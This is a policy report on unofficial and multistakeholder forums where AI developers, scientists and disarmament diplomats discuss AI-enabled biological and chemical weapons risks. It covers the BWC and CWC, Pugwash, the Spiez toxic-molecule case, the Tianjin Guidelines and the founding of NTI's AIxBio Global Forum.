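# Unofficial and multistakeholder forums on AI and weapons of mass destruction: who met, what they produced and who was missing

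## Why AI developers and weapons treaty experts meet outside official negotiations

Since 2023, non-governmental organisations, treaty secretariats and a few governments have held meetings on whether artificial intelligence could help someone make a weapon of mass destruction, and on how to prevent it. The participants come from professions that have little regular contact: staff of the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models (frontier developers), biologists and chemists, specialists in preventing the misuse of dangerous organisms, and disarmament diplomats. Most of the meetings concern biological weapons, and fewer concern chemical weapons. Each kind of weapon has its own treaty, under which only governments take decisions. The meetings therefore run alongside the official negotiations, and any agreements participants reach are not binding.

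### Tracks and forums

Diplomats classify talks by who takes part. Track I talks are between governments, such as the sessions in Geneva where states negotiate over the biological weapons treaty. In Track 1.5 talks, officials meet outside experts but take part in an unofficial capacity. *Multi-Track Diplomacy Explained*, a primer from the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a non-profit security organisation, gives the China-U.S. Strategic Nuclear Dynamics Dialogue as an example. Two American policy institutes ran it in turn from 2004 to 2019, and it brought together serving and retired officials and officers from both countries, along with think-tank researchers. Track II talks don't involve governments. NTI started a Track II dialogue between American and Russian specialists after publishing a report in 2018 on cyber threats to nuclear weapons.

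Unofficial meetings appeal to officials because they can speak freely there. Jennifer Staats of the United States Institute of Peace (USIP) points out that officials in a closed Track 1.5 meeting can depart from their government's talking points and try out an idea before it enters the policy process. Such a meeting can also keep a channel open when official talks break down. But the participants have no authority to settle anything, so somebody has to carry their ideas back into government. This sometimes happens, as when the talks that led to the 1993 Oslo Accords between Israel and the Palestine Liberation Organization began as Track II and ended as Track I.

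These terms were developed for wars and rival states. They fit AI imperfectly because they classify people by their relation to a government, while the party most often absent from disarmament negotiations on AI is a company. That is why there is a further term, "multistakeholder forum", for a standing or repeated meeting in which companies, researchers, civil society and officials all take part. The main example is the AIxBio Global Forum, which NTI founded (AIxBio is shorthand for the use of AI in the life sciences). Organisers apply all these labels loosely. Johnny Walsh, also of USIP, attributes part of the apparent growth of Track II to relabelling, because academic exchanges that always took place are now often called Track II. Judging how much a meeting matters requires knowing who attended, in what capacity, and whom they reported to afterwards.

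### Two treaties with very different machinery

The Biological Weapons Convention (BWC), in force since 1975, was the first treaty to outlaw an entire category of weapons. Its members may never develop, produce, acquire or keep biological weapons, or help anyone else do so. By September 2025 the treaty had 189 States Parties, according to the BWC Implementation Support Unit's *Convention on the Prohibition of the Development, Production and Stockpiling of Bacteriological* (2025), a background paper for a United Nations conference. No international organisation implements the treaty, and it has no inspectors. The Support Unit, a Geneva office that the States Parties pay for, services their meetings and collects their reports. In 2022 they decided to enlarge it from three staff to four. States exchange annual reports on matters such as their laboratories, disease outbreaks and vaccine plants,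 and the highest number to take part in a year was 113. A government that suspects another of cheating can consult that government or ask the UN Security Council to investigate.

Decisions under the BWC are made by consensus, so any delegation can hold up a text. Richard Guthrie, who has reported on the treaty's meetings for two decades, explains in CBW Events' *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026) that agreement becomes possible once each delegation thinks the good in a package outweighs the bad. Review conferences meet only about every five years, and the next two are due in 2027 and 2032. A working group has been negotiating since 2023 on issues including verification and a standing source of scientific advice, and its last session is due in December 2026.

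Unlike the BWC, the Chemical Weapons Convention (CWC), in force since 1997, has a body to verify it, the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) in The Hague. States declare their relevant sites and activities, and OPCW inspectors visit to check the declarations. Much of this work is based on three lists, or schedules, of chemicals, ranging from substances with little or no peaceful purpose to ones that industry makes in bulk. By the end of August 2025, inspectors had carried out 4,891 industry inspections in more than 80 countries, according to the OPCW's *Convention on the Prohibition of the Development, Production, Stockpiling and Use* (2025). They had also confirmed the destruction of all 72,304 tons of chemical weapons that members had declared. Any member may demand a short-notice inspection of another, and only a three-quarters majority of the OPCW's Executive Council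 can stop it, but no member has ever demanded one. Four states remain outside the treaty: Egypt, Israel (which has signed but not ratified), North Korea and South Sudan.

According to the OPCW's *Scientific Advisory Board*, the organisation also has a board of 25 independent scientific experts from member states, who serve in a personal capacity and advise the Director-General. When he wanted advice on AI, he could appoint a temporary group under the board and give it a year to work. An AI company with a worrying result in chemistry therefore has an obvious place to report it, while the nearest equivalent for biology is an office of four people whose main task is administration.

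Even so, the CWC's controls rely on assumptions that AI may weaken. The temporary group found in OPCW's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) that tools which speed up legitimate chemistry could also reduce the expertise and time needed to design or modify toxic chemicals. It added that laboratories run by software and used remotely could change the signs inspectors have traditionally relied on to recognise weapons-related work. A list of known chemicals and a register of known sites are less help against a new compound designed on a computer and ordered from a remote laboratory. This is a projection, and the group noted that automated laboratories remain most common in advanced research settings.

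### Who holds the knowledge and who holds the authority

Frontier developers know things about their models that treaty delegations cannot find out for themselves. Before a release, developers run capability evaluations, which test what a model can do on specified tasks. Some also commission uplift studies, which compare how people perform with and without access to AI. Developers publish only some of the results, and delegations have no say in whether a company releases a model. In treaty meetings, where companies have no vote, delegations have the legal authority to say what a treaty requires and long experience in getting states that distrust one another to agree on wording.

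AI developers have some part in official treaty work. The OPCW's temporary group on AI had 15 members, one of whom worked for Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory. The group reported to the Scientific Advisory Board, which advises the Director-General, but member states make the decisions. The BWC had no standing advisory body for developers to join, although non-governmental organisations can register for its meetings and hold side events.

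The BWC delegations are aware of the problem. At the opening of the working group's August 2026 session, its chair, Ambassador Frederico Meyer of Brazil, mentioned recent reports that researchers had used AI to design viruses not seen before in nature. He warned, according to CBW Events, that a gap could open between what the technology can do and the collective ability to govern it. Delegations may not be able to close that gap from their side. Several at that session had only one person available most of the time, so they could not follow all the small groups meeting in parallel, let alone the technical literature on AI.

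NTI's white paper *AIxBio Global Forum Structure and Goals* makes the case for the separate forum it was setting up. NTI argued that a handful of mostly Western governments had led the governance of AI, that work on technical safeguards was fragmented among a few companies and organisations in the same countries, and that no international platform brought the different groups together on biological risk. NTI had an interest in finding this gap because it was proposing to fill it, but the membership and procedures of the two treaties support its main point. The paper also reports a participant's remark that explains why countries without an AI industry might attend: benefiting from AI takes years of investment, while "the risks will come for free".

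AI developers and weapons treaty experts meet outside official negotiations partly because the official process is slow. NTI considered the International Civil Aviation Organization, the UN agency that sets standards for air travel, as a long-term model, but noted that its standards take around two years to develop, which is probably too slow for AI. NTI also thought governments were unlikely to agree to create a new UN body. Secrecy is another obstacle, and unofficial meetings don't remove it. A developer may regard the design of its safeguards as commercial property, and a detailed account of how a model failed a safety test may be an information hazard, meaning true information whose spread could help someone do harm. A small closed meeting is a better place to present such material than a treaty meeting with 189 members, but participants may be unable to share what they learn with the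 delegations that were absent.

### What developers have to report

The evidence on AI and biological weapons is hard for outsiders to interpret, which gives AI developers and weapons treaty experts a reason to talk. Developers set capability thresholds in advance and promise stronger safeguards for systems that reach them. In July 2025 OpenAI treated its ChatGPT agent, a system that carries out tasks on a computer for its user, as having reached the "High" level in biology. It applied the safeguards as a precaution, without claiming to have shown that the system could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm.

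Anthropic uses two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, one for help with known weapons and a higher one for help with novel ones. In its June 2026 system card (the safety document that accompanies a release) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, the company reported that Mythos 5 without its safeguards "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors", but judged that the model had not crossed the higher threshold. Anthropic wrote the thresholds, ran the assessment and drew the conclusion, so a diplomat who wants to know how close the decision was has to ask the company.

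The most direct test with people in a laboratory gave a less alarming result. In a randomised trial published in February 2026, 153 novices attempted biology laboratory tasks, some with help from mid-2025 AI models and some without. The groups did not differ significantly on the primary endpoint, the outcome that the trial was chiefly designed to measure. This is better evidence than a written quiz because beginners in a laboratory often fail for lack of manual skill or troubleshooting ability. But the result does not exclude a modest effect, and developers have since replaced the models with more capable ones. No comparable laboratory trial of novices using 2026 models appears to have come out by early October 2026.

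These findings conflict less than they seem to. The trial measured beginners, while Anthropic's warning concerned well-resourced actors, who may already have the laboratory skills beginners lack and need a different kind of help. OpenAI was unsure how capable its system was when it classified it as "High". But a delegate who had seen only that classification would think the matter urgent, while one who had seen only the trial's main result would not. Neither treaty has a routine procedure for delegates to hear from the people who ran the tests.

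### Five things a forum can produce

Organisers of unofficial meetings usually describe them as useful. It helps to check this claim separately for each kind of result, because each requires different evidence.

| Product | What it consists of | What would show it |
|---|---|---|
| Shared understanding | People from different fields agree on what the risks are, or on where exactly they disagree | A meeting report that gives the range of participants; later statements by delegations or companies that use the same assessment |
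| A statement | A text that individuals or organisations endorse | The text and its signatories, and whether officials and companies signed in their own names |
| A technical practice | A way of testing models, a standard, or a rule such as managed access (giving a tool only to users who meet stated conditions) | A published method, and its use by somebody outside the forum |
| An institution | A lasting body with its own mandate, staff and money | Legal registration, a budget, and work that continues without the founder |
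| A change in official text or company conduct | New words in a treaty document or law, or a different practice at a developer | Dated versions from before and after, and a trace that links the change to the meeting |

Shared understanding is one of the hardest benefits of these meetings to demonstrate, though it is the easiest to claim. In February 2024 the InterAcademy Partnership, a network of science academies, hosted 38 technical experts from 32 countries in Trieste, Italy, for a trial run of a scientific advisory body for the Biological Weapons Convention, with AI as its subject. The participants agreed that AI trends needed continuous review. Their report is good evidence that a mixed group of that size can reach a common assessment, but not that any government changed its mind. Evidence of that would have to come from what delegations said afterwards in Geneva.

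It is easier to check whether a forum has produced an institution, particularly when the founder has set a date. For example, NTI wrote in its white paper that the AIxBio Global Forum should become an independent entity with dedicated staff within two to three years. A technical practice, such as a testing method, remains a proposal even after publication until someone outside the forum uses it.

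Official texts give the clearest record of unofficial work's influence, but states can weaken or delete references to it during negotiations. The draft report before the BWC working group in August 2026 mentioned the Tianjin Biosecurity Guidelines, a set of principles for scientists' codes of conduct that academics had drafted outside the treaty process. According to CBW Events, an earlier version would have had states "endorse" the guidelines, while the current one had them "acknowledge" the guidelines. Iran preferred "take note", and the United States proposed deleting the sentence. China said that "acknowledge" was as far as it could go.

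Even where the words do change, somebody has to show that the meeting caused the change. NTI credits one of its own Track 1.5 dialogues, on the security of nuclear materials, with ideas that governments adopted at the Nuclear Security Summits of 2010 to 2016. But NTI says the dialogue started in 2014, so it can have influenced only the later summits, and governments' own advisers may have reached the same ideas independently. Rosarie Tucci of USIP calls the step from an unofficial group to an official process "transfer", and her examples range from speeches and op-eds to confidential briefings and memos. A confidential briefing may matter a great deal and leave no public record. Many of these meetings also follow the Chatham House Rule, which lets participants use what they heard but not attribute it to a speaker or an organisation. The lack of a public record is therefore only weak evidence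 that a forum had no effect, though an organiser's claim of influence is weak evidence too. A delegation's working paper that cites the forum, or a developer's safety document that names the forum's method as the one it used, would be much stronger evidence of influence.

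## Earlier meetings of scientists and arms control experts, to 2022

In the 1950s, scientists began meeting across political divides to discuss weapons of mass destruction, and later meetings on AI used many of the same methods. By 2022, such meetings had prompted a widely discussed demonstration of how AI could be misused in chemistry and produced a set of principles for biologists. The meetings' effect on treaties is much harder to establish.

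### Pugwash and the academies

In 1955 a manifesto by Bertrand Russell, Albert Einstein and other scientists urged their colleagues to "assemble in conference" and assess the dangers of weapons of mass destruction. The first conference followed in July 1957. According to British Pugwash's *What is Pugwash?*, 22 scientists met in Pugwash, Nova Scotia, the birthplace of the philanthropist Cyrus Eaton, who had offered to host them. The Pugwash Conferences kept the name and now have national groups in over 30 countries.

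Rethinking Security (2025) describes how participants came as individuals, mostly spoke off the record, and had a channel to senior levels of government through the meetings. An American physicist and a Soviet colleague could argue in private and then report the conversation to officials at home. This is Track II diplomacy, although the Soviet Academy of Sciences was a state body and its members had less freedom than the Americans to speak for themselves. From the 1980s, the US National Academy of Sciences held similar closed talks with the Soviet academy and with Chinese scientists.

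Accounts differ on how much Pugwash contributed to arms control treaties. The Nobel Prize's *Pugwash Conferences on Science and World Affairs* credits the meetings with "useful background roles" in preparing a series of agreements, including the Partial Test Ban Treaty of 1963, the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty of 1972, the BWC and the CWC. British Pugwash writes that working groups helped draw up several of the treaties, and Rethinking Security writes that many people credit the conferences with laying the treaties' foundations. Laying the foundations is a stronger claim than playing a background role, because it suggests that the treaties might not have happened without Pugwash.

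The ABM Treaty, which limited American and Soviet defences against missiles, is the most closely argued case. At Pugwash meetings, American scientists argued that such defences would only push the other side to build more missiles. Some Soviet colleagues came to agree, and a few of them had access to the Soviet leadership. These discussions are easier to document than their effect on Moscow's decision, because Moscow had other reasons to want a treaty, including the cost of building the defences.

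It is hard to say how much private conversations among scientists contributed to the 1963 test ban treaty, because fallout from nuclear tests had also alarmed voters in many countries. The physicist von Hippel (2025), in *The Role of Scientists in Reducing Nuclear Threats*, began his account of the treaty with one such test, the American "Bravo" test of 1954, which had the force of 15 million tons of TNT. He told a Pugwash meeting in Hiroshima that politicians are more likely to listen to scientists when the public is engaged. If von Hippel is right, off-the-record meetings have a built-in weakness, since they do nothing to engage the public.

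The political scientist Chen (2019), in *Transnational Scientific Communities Facilitate Cooperation in the International Nuclear Regime*, found statistical evidence that nuclear cooperation between states and scientific ties through Pugwash reinforced each other. This supports the idea that the meetings mattered, but it also means some of the contact between scientists happened because governments were already getting on better.

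Rubinson (2019), in *Pugwash literature review*, points to problems with the Pugwash archive that make the organisation's influence hard to judge, and notes that scholars have paid less attention to its funding and to the role of communism in the conferences. The scientists who led Pugwash also wrote its official history, in which they reduced Eaton's part to money and logistics. On this evidence, Pugwash probably helped some American and Soviet officials understand each other's reasoning, but it remains uncertain whether any treaty would have failed without it.

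A later Pugwash study group shows more clearly what such meetings could and could not do about biological weapons. In the late 1990s states were negotiating a protocol to add a verification system to the BWC. *Noordwijk meeting of the CBW Study Group* (Feakes 1999) reports that some 27 people from 13 countries met in the Netherlands in May 1999 to discuss what the early years of the CWC could teach the negotiators. *Oegstgeest meeting of the CBW Study Group* (Feakes 2000) describes a further meeting in April 2000, which drew about 37 people from 15 countries. Chinese and Indian participants attended both meetings, and three Dutch ministries helped to pay for them. In 2001 the United States rejected the negotiators' work and the protocol talks collapsed, so there was no treaty text in which to use the group's expertise. But Daniel Feakes, who wrote both reports, later headed the BWC's Implementation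 Support Unit. People who move from unofficial meetings into official posts may have more influence than the documents, though their influence is even harder to measure.

### The Spiez conference and the toxic molecules

In 2014 Switzerland started a conference series, Spiez CONVERGENCE, with the narrower purpose of identifying advances in chemistry and biology that could affect the chemical and biological weapons treaties. Spiez Laboratory, the Swiss federal institute for protection against nuclear, biological and chemical weapons, runs it with the Center for Security Studies at ETH Zurich. In *Assessing emerging technologies from an arms control perspective* (Brackmann, Gemünden and colleagues, 2022), the organisers describe how they look for research that could affect the treaties and invite the people doing it, from universities, start-ups and multinational companies, to discuss it with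 arms control officials. They also conclude that some developments need no further watching, which is useful to diplomats with little time. Spiez staff take the findings to treaty meetings. In *Spiez CONVERGENCE 2018*, Mogl and Schmidt (2018) presented that year's topics to diplomats at the OPCW.

For the 2021 conference, the organisers invited Collaborations Pharmaceuticals, a small company in North Carolina that used machine learning to search for new medicines. They asked it to talk about how such technology could be misused. The company's scientists had never considered the question, because they worked on computers and handled no dangerous substances. While preparing the talk, they decided to test whether their generative model, software that proposes new molecules, could be made to propose toxic ones.

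In under six hours the model proposed tens of thousands of candidate molecules, including known chemical warfare agents and new structures that the software predicted would be even more toxic. Brackmann and colleagues report that speakers often start to think about misuse only after they receive an invitation. Here the invitation led to an experiment that the company would probably not have run otherwise, a direct effect of a kind that could seldom be attributed to Pugwash.

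Scientists and officials at the conference were the first to hear the result. In March 2022 Fabio Urbina and Sean Ekins of the company published it in the journal *Nature Machine Intelligence* with Filippa Lentzos of King's College London and Cédric Invernizzi of Spiez Laboratory. They withheld operational details and suggested a hotline to the authorities for anyone who learned of people developing toxic molecules for non-medical purposes. King's College London's *Artificial intelligence could be repurposed to create new biochemical weapons* (2022) called the article a "wake-up call" for companies that use AI to find drugs. Ekins also presented the case in slides hosted by the US National Academies, *Dual Use of Artificial Intelligence-powered Drug Discovery*. The OPCW's Director-General spoke at the next Spiez conference, in September 2022, and the OPCW (2022) published his speech.

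Critics replied that designing a molecule is a long way from making one. The company made none of the molecules, did not check whether anyone could make them, and relied on untested predictions of toxicity. In *A different shade of grey*, von Csefalvay (2022) called the prospect of AI inventing chemical weapons an "unreasonable spectre", given how many such agents already exist. Brackmann and colleagues, who had hosted the talk, accepted much of this. Chemists know how to make the traditional agents and have published parts of the methods, so someone who wanted a chemical weapon would find a traditional agent easier to make than a new one.

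The objection is valid, but it doesn't undermine the article's main finding. *Drugging the Undruggable in Oncology*, a 2026 review of AI in drug design, distinguishes how easily the tool could be redirected, which the experiment showed, from how toxic the individual molecules are, which it didn't. The CWC bans the use of any toxic chemical as a weapon, so using a new compound as one would be illegal even if it were on none of the treaty's schedules.

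The scientists said they would restrict access to future models, citing the example of GPT-3, the language model that OpenAI at first opened only to users on a waiting list. Their plan is an early case of managed access, although it was only one small company's intention and did not cover the many other firms using similar software. In July 2022 the scientists returned to the subject in a letter, Urbina, Lentzos and colleagues' *A teachable moment for dual-use*.

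### The Tianjin Biosecurity Guidelines

The Tianjin Biosecurity Guidelines for Codes of Conduct for Scientists began in the BWC process, went to academics for redrafting, and then returned to that process. In 2016 China and Pakistan submitted a model code of conduct for biologists to the BWC's Eighth Review Conference. Experts at Tianjin University had written it, and the university says two Chinese ministries supported the work. Two years later the university, the Chinese foreign ministry and the BWC's Support Unit held a workshop in Tianjin. Wang, Song and Zhang (2021) recall in *Tianjin Biosecurity Guidelines for codes of conduct for scientists* that Ljupčo Gjorgjinski, who had chaired the treaty's annual meeting, proposed at the workshop that the text be named after the city.

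In January 2021 the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, an American research centre, and the InterAcademy Partnership joined Tianjin University in writing a new version. The Center convened two online meetings of experts, in April and May, to comment on the drafts (Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, 2021). Peter McGrath, the Partnership's coordinator, drafted and edited parts of the text, and M. Iqbal Parker of South Africa also took an active part, according to the InterAcademy Partnership's *IAP endorses Tianjin Biosecurity Guidelines*. The US State Department and the Chinese foreign ministry supported the project while the two governments were quarrelling over the origins of Covid-19.

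Sources disagree on how many countries were represented in the drafting. The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security's *Developing Ethical Standards for Life Science Researchers* (2023) lists 21 experts from 15 countries at the April meeting. Wang and colleagues report more than 20 scientists from 16 countries. China's ambassador, Zhang (2021), mentioned scientists from 21 countries when sending the text to the UN Secretary-General in *Letter dated 23 September 2021 from the Permanent Representative of China*. The higher figure may include people who commented outside the two meetings, or someone may have confused the number of experts with the number of countries. All the counts come from organisers or supporters, but even the lowest describes a broader group than the two governments behind the original proposal.

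The text consists of ten short principles, all voluntary. Among other things they ask:

- scientists to know the laws on biological weapons and to look for risks of misuse at every stage of a project;
- scientists and journals to weigh the benefits of publishing a finding against the harm it could do;
- institutions to train staff regularly, and to stop anyone from using their equipment or expertise for harmful purposes;
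- everyone involved to cooperate across borders, including by helping others to respond to biological threats.

"Scientists" here includes people who fund, manage or oversee biological work, in companies as well as universities. The guidelines do not mention AI, but they cover the misuse of biological data, so they would fairly clearly apply to a firm that trains a model on genetic data. They probably would not apply to the developer of a general-purpose chatbot, even if the chatbot could answer a biologist's questions.

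On 7 July 2021 six leaders of the InterAcademy Partnership signed its *Certificate of Endorsement* (2021). This gave the guidelines the support of a network of more than 140 academies, but the endorsement was not independent, because the Partnership had helped to write them. The guidelines' backers then wanted the BWC's approval. There was a precedent in chemistry, where the OPCW had commissioned The Hague Ethical Guidelines in 2015 and professional associations had added them to their training. In 2022 the InterAcademy Partnership published an argument that the OPCW's support was one reason for this success.

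In April 2022 China and Pakistan submitted a working paper, co-sponsored by Brazil, called *The Tianjin Biosecurity Guidelines for Codes of Conduct for Scientists* (2022). It asked the Ninth Review Conference to endorse the guidelines and to have states report on how they had spread them. Johns Hopkins sent a delegation to Geneva that November to urge the same thing. The proposal had broad support, but in the last days of the conference delegations kept removing disputed passages to reach consensus, and the endorsement was among the text they removed, according to CBW Events' *The Final Document of the Review Conference and some reflections* (2023). They also removed references to gender issues and a planned database on assistance, so the loss of the endorsement does not show that states particularly objected to the guidelines.

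The guidelines began as a Chinese proposal and an American centre helped to write them, so institutions in both countries could cite them. This mattered more once AI was the subject. In December 2025 both the Tianjin and the Johns Hopkins centres endorsed INHR's *Recommendations to Governments on Mitigating AIxBio Risks* (2025), which came out of a dialogue of American, Chinese and other experts. The recommendations call the guidelines "a useful example and precedent" for codes of conduct that AI and biotechnology companies might help to write. The guidelines were still not acceptable to everyone, as the American proposal of August 2026 to delete a mention of them shows.

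### The missing AI developers

Governments had ties to all of these meetings but did not formally take part in them. Dutch ministries helped pay for the Pugwash study group, the Swiss government supported Spiez, and two foreign ministries backed the drafting of the Tianjin Guidelines. This support helped the organisers reach officials. Most participants came from professions with some responsibility for the danger they discussed, with physicists addressing nuclear weapons and chemists and biologists addressing the other weapons.

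No large AI developer seems to have had a significant role. The company in the Spiez case was tiny and controlled its own software, so the people who discovered the problem could also restrict access. The same was not true of the general-purpose models that companies such as OpenAI were building. OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, during the first week of the BWC Review Conference.

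## The founding of the AIxBio Global Forum, 2023 to 2024

NTI created the AIxBio Global Forum to carry out a recommendation from its October 2023 report. During 2024 it held a scoping meeting, a first online meeting and a discussion in Cambridge, England, and ran two working groups. It also wrote a white paper on what sort of organisation the Forum should become. Unlike the earlier meetings on biological weapons, the Forum included large AI developers from its first full meeting.

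### The report that recommended a forum

Carter, Wheeler and colleagues interviewed more than 30 specialists in AI, biology and security for *The Convergence of Artificial Intelligence and the Life Sciences* (2023). The interviews covered several kinds of technology. Large language models, such as the one behind ChatGPT, can explain published biology to people with little training. Biological AI models, which NTI calls biodesign tools, learn mainly from biological data and can propose new proteins or other biological parts. Scientists were also starting to use software and robots for some steps of laboratory work. The interviewees broadly agreed that these tools would let more people engineer biology, but disagreed about which posed the greatest risk.

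The case for a forum came from what interviewees said about cooperation. Some developers of language models had begun testing them with biosecurity specialists, but each company made its own arrangements and had few chances to learn from the others. Safeguards for biological AI models were less developed. Many of these models come from university groups that publish their work openly, and users who download a model can remove its safeguards. A few interviewees added that there was very little information on how developers of smaller models, or those in other parts of the world, were handling the problem.

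Carter and her co-authors therefore recommended an international "AI-Bio Forum" that would meet regularly, share good practice on safeguards, watch for new risks and establish norms. Its members would include AI developers from companies and universities, and biosecurity experts from governments and civil society. The recommendation did not represent a consensus of the interviewees. A few of them wanted a formal international body modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites. Others thought AI was changing too fast, and affected too many sectors, for such central oversight. A forum without formal powers could start work before this dispute was settled.

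The report names 27 interviewees, among them staff of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind and two US government officials. All worked at institutions in the United States, the United Kingdom or elsewhere in Europe. NTI later criticised Western dominance of AI governance, but its own evidence for a global forum came from people at Western institutions. Such a forum may still have been needed, but these interviewees were poorly placed to judge whether specialists in Nigeria or China wanted one, or what they would want from it.

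NTI launched the report at AI Fringe, a programme of events held alongside the British government's AI Safety Summit. Carter notes that the summit's discussion paper on the risks of frontier AI cited the report. On 1 November, as the summit opened, The National (2023) reported the call for a forum.

### The meetings of 2024

On 11 January 2024, NTI convened experts in synthetic biology, machine learning, bioinformatics and security policy to plan the Forum. NTI announced that the Forum would aim for a shared understanding of the risks, better methods for testing and safeguarding AI models, and global norms.

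The Forum itself first met online on 10 and 11 April. More than 25 people attended, including representatives of Anthropic and Google DeepMind, experts from China, India, Nigeria, the United Kingdom and the United States, and representatives of multilateral institutions that NTI did not name. They discussed the Forum's scope, structure and first priorities. NTI reported that they supported the project, but people who accept an invitation to a founding meeting are likely to favour the idea.

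After the April meeting, NTI reworded the Forum's aims. The January version had mentioned only norms, but the Forum would now promote "the adoption of national and global governance mechanisms", which could include laws. The white paper's operational goals, written soon afterwards, left out governance mechanisms and focused on shared understanding, research and practical tools. By 2026, NTI's web page for the project, *AIxBio Global Forum*, had returned to the April wording. The choice affects whom the Forum most needs to attract, because it can improve testing methods mainly by working with companies and researchers but needs governments to make new rules.

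In early June more than 25 experts met in Cambridge. NTI had announced this as the Forum's next meeting, to be held within NTI's annual Biosecurity Innovation and Risk Reduction Initiative, which covers biotechnology more widely. Afterwards NTI described the participants as members of the Initiative who had expressed support for establishing the Forum. The Forum was therefore hard to distinguish from NTI's other expert meetings at this stage.

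The Cambridge participants discussed the white paper and a draft research agenda. NTI's *Research Agenda for Safeguarding AI-Bio Capabilities* (2024) sets out the open questions and the work under way for each stage of building an AI model, from collecting data to controlling access after release. It names companies, universities and government institutes working on most of the questions for language models. For biological AI models, it lists "no coordinated effort" under several headings, including control of training data, training methods that suppress dangerous abilities, and built-in refusal of dangerous requests.

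One open question was whether a developer could make a biological AI model safer by leaving dangerous pathogens out of its training data. The developers of Evo, a model trained on DNA, had tried this by excluding viruses that infect eukaryotes, the group that includes humans and other animals, plants and fungi. But according to *Developing Guardrails for AI Biodesign Tools* (Carter, Wheeler and colleagues, 2024), a report that drew on the Cambridge discussions, nobody had tested how well Evo performed on those viruses. Many of the experts consulted for the report were sceptical of the approach, because developers want these models to work on problems that were not in their training data. An experiment with OpenFold, software that predicts the shapes of proteins, supported the sceptics. When its developers removed broad groups of protein shapes from the training data, the software still predicted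 those shapes almost as well.

### Two working groups

In the autumn NTI convened two technical working groups, with more than 50 experts in total from AI companies, universities and biosecurity organisations. The group on safeguards for biological AI models met online on 25 September. According to Teran's article for NTI, its recommendations concern the point at which someone turns a digital design into physical DNA.

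Companies make DNA to order, and many of them compare each order with the sequences of known pathogens and toxins. A biological AI model might design a protein that does the same harm as a known toxin but has an unfamiliar sequence, and the comparison could miss it. The group discussed two ways of closing this gap:

- A biological AI model could record metadata, meaning information about how a user arrived at a design, which would help a DNA company to judge what the customer intended. A project to standardise what these records contain, and in what format, was already under way.
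- Developers could screen what users put into the models and what comes out. Checking for similarity to known sequences would not be enough, so researchers would also have to find ways of predicting harm from a protein's structure or function.

Both measures depend on users staying within a system that applies them, because someone who runs a downloaded copy of a model could switch off the screening or the recording. Carter and colleagues therefore hypothesized that built-in safeguards would also require managed access, and suggested pilot projects for both. For example, they proposed a shared platform that would make biological AI models easy for legitimate users to work with while keeping others out.

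The second group, on horizon scanning, risk assessment and evaluations, met on 17 October. Its members wanted robust ways to spot technical advances that change the risk, standardised evaluations of AI models with a larger role for third parties, and a high-level account of the dangers for a wider audience. Unlike the September group, they did not point to a project already in progress. NTI planned to convene both groups regularly through 2025 and to hold the next full Forum meeting in December 2024. The working groups prepare material for the full Forum, which discusses it before issuing statements or recommendations. The Forum's main publications came later.

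### Seven organisations as possible models

In the white paper, NTI looked for a structure that would give the Forum international reach and technical expertise, and let it keep pace with the technology and deal with governments. It compared seven existing organisations and found a drawback in each.

| Organisation | What it is | What NTI valued | The drawback NTI found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Global Partnership on AI | An expert body with a secretariat inside the OECD, an intergovernmental economic organisation | Globally representative, with technical and social expertise | Develops no standards or tools and does not put its recommendations into practice |
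| Partnership on AI | An independent non-profit whose members include companies and other non-profits | Research and guidance for businesses | Had not yet developed standards or tools; no government representation |
| Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations (CEPI) | A foundation that uses public and private money to finance research | Can act on future risks and support new technology | Influences markets instead of developing standards or tools |
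| World Institute for Nuclear Security | A non-governmental membership organisation | Supports people who work with nuclear materials | Does not set standards or support research |
| International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) | A UN agency | Representative; produces technical standards | Standards take more than two years |
| International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science (IBBIS) | An independent foundation that works with industry and public bodies | Develops tools and tries to strengthen standards | May have limited reach without official ties to the UN |
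| World Economic Forum | A global non-profit | Brings business and government together | Does not set standards or develop tools |

Five of the seven have a similar drawback, which is that they do not produce standards. Of the other two, ICAO has the authority of a UN agency but works slowly, and IBBIS can move faster but may have little influence over governments. None of the seven works under a weapons treaty. NTI did not discuss the BWC in the white paper, but wrote in general terms about relationships with the UN and standard-setting bodies. That left open how the Forum's conclusions would reach the delegations in Geneva that can act on biological weapons.

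For the short term, NTI recommended combining features of the World Economic Forum and IBBIS. From the World Economic Forum it took the practice of including both industry and the public sector in the governing structure, so that each would trust the result. From IBBIS it took a technical group working on specific tools, along with a board and advisory group meant to balance regional representation against the ability to act quickly. NTI had incubated IBBIS, so it had practical experience of launching such a body, but it was also assessing its own creation, which was still very new.

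NTI did not explain how the Forum would choose its members or settle disagreements. It wanted to protect scientific advice from undue political influence, but it proposed no conflict-of-interest rules for AI companies, which would help govern a body that makes recommendations about their products. It was more specific about working groups, which would be temporary, draw members based on their interest and ability to contribute, and look for solutions that countries at different stages of AI development could realistically adopt.

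### Speed against authority

NTI expected the Forum to outgrow its early structure and considered three long-term homes for it. The most ambitious was a UN agency or another international standard-setting body, with ICAO as the example. ICAO is based on a convention that 193 countries have joined. An elected council, whose members include states of "chief importance" in air transport, makes decisions between meetings of the full assembly. Independent experts do the technical work while industry and member states observe. NTI thought a similar arrangement could give every country a place and still draw on the experience of the countries where most AI is developed.

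The comparison with aviation has limits. NTI pointed out that it is much harder to say who represents the AI industry than who represents the airlines. The incentives also differ, which NTI did not discuss. Airlines benefit from following common standards because they need them to fly between countries, but an AI developer that adopts a costly biosecurity safeguard may gain nothing if its competitors ignore it. NTI hoped that a streamlined version of ICAO's procedure could keep up with AI, but did not say which steps to remove. The many stages of consultation help make ICAO's standards credible, so standards produced by a shorter procedure might carry less authority.

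The Forum could instead remain an independent international organisation. It would keep its speed and its focus on AI and biology but have less influence over global norms. For this option, NTI said the Forum would have to show that it could develop effective ways of reducing risk and that the people who mattered were adopting them, not just attending and expressing support.

Housing the Forum inside an existing AI initiative, such as the Partnership on AI, would spare it the work of recruiting companies and technical experts. But the Partnership had no explicit focus on biological risk, lacked the standing of a UN agency and, by NTI's own comparison, had no government representation. This looks like the weakest of the three choices, since the Forum would give up some independence and gain little authority.

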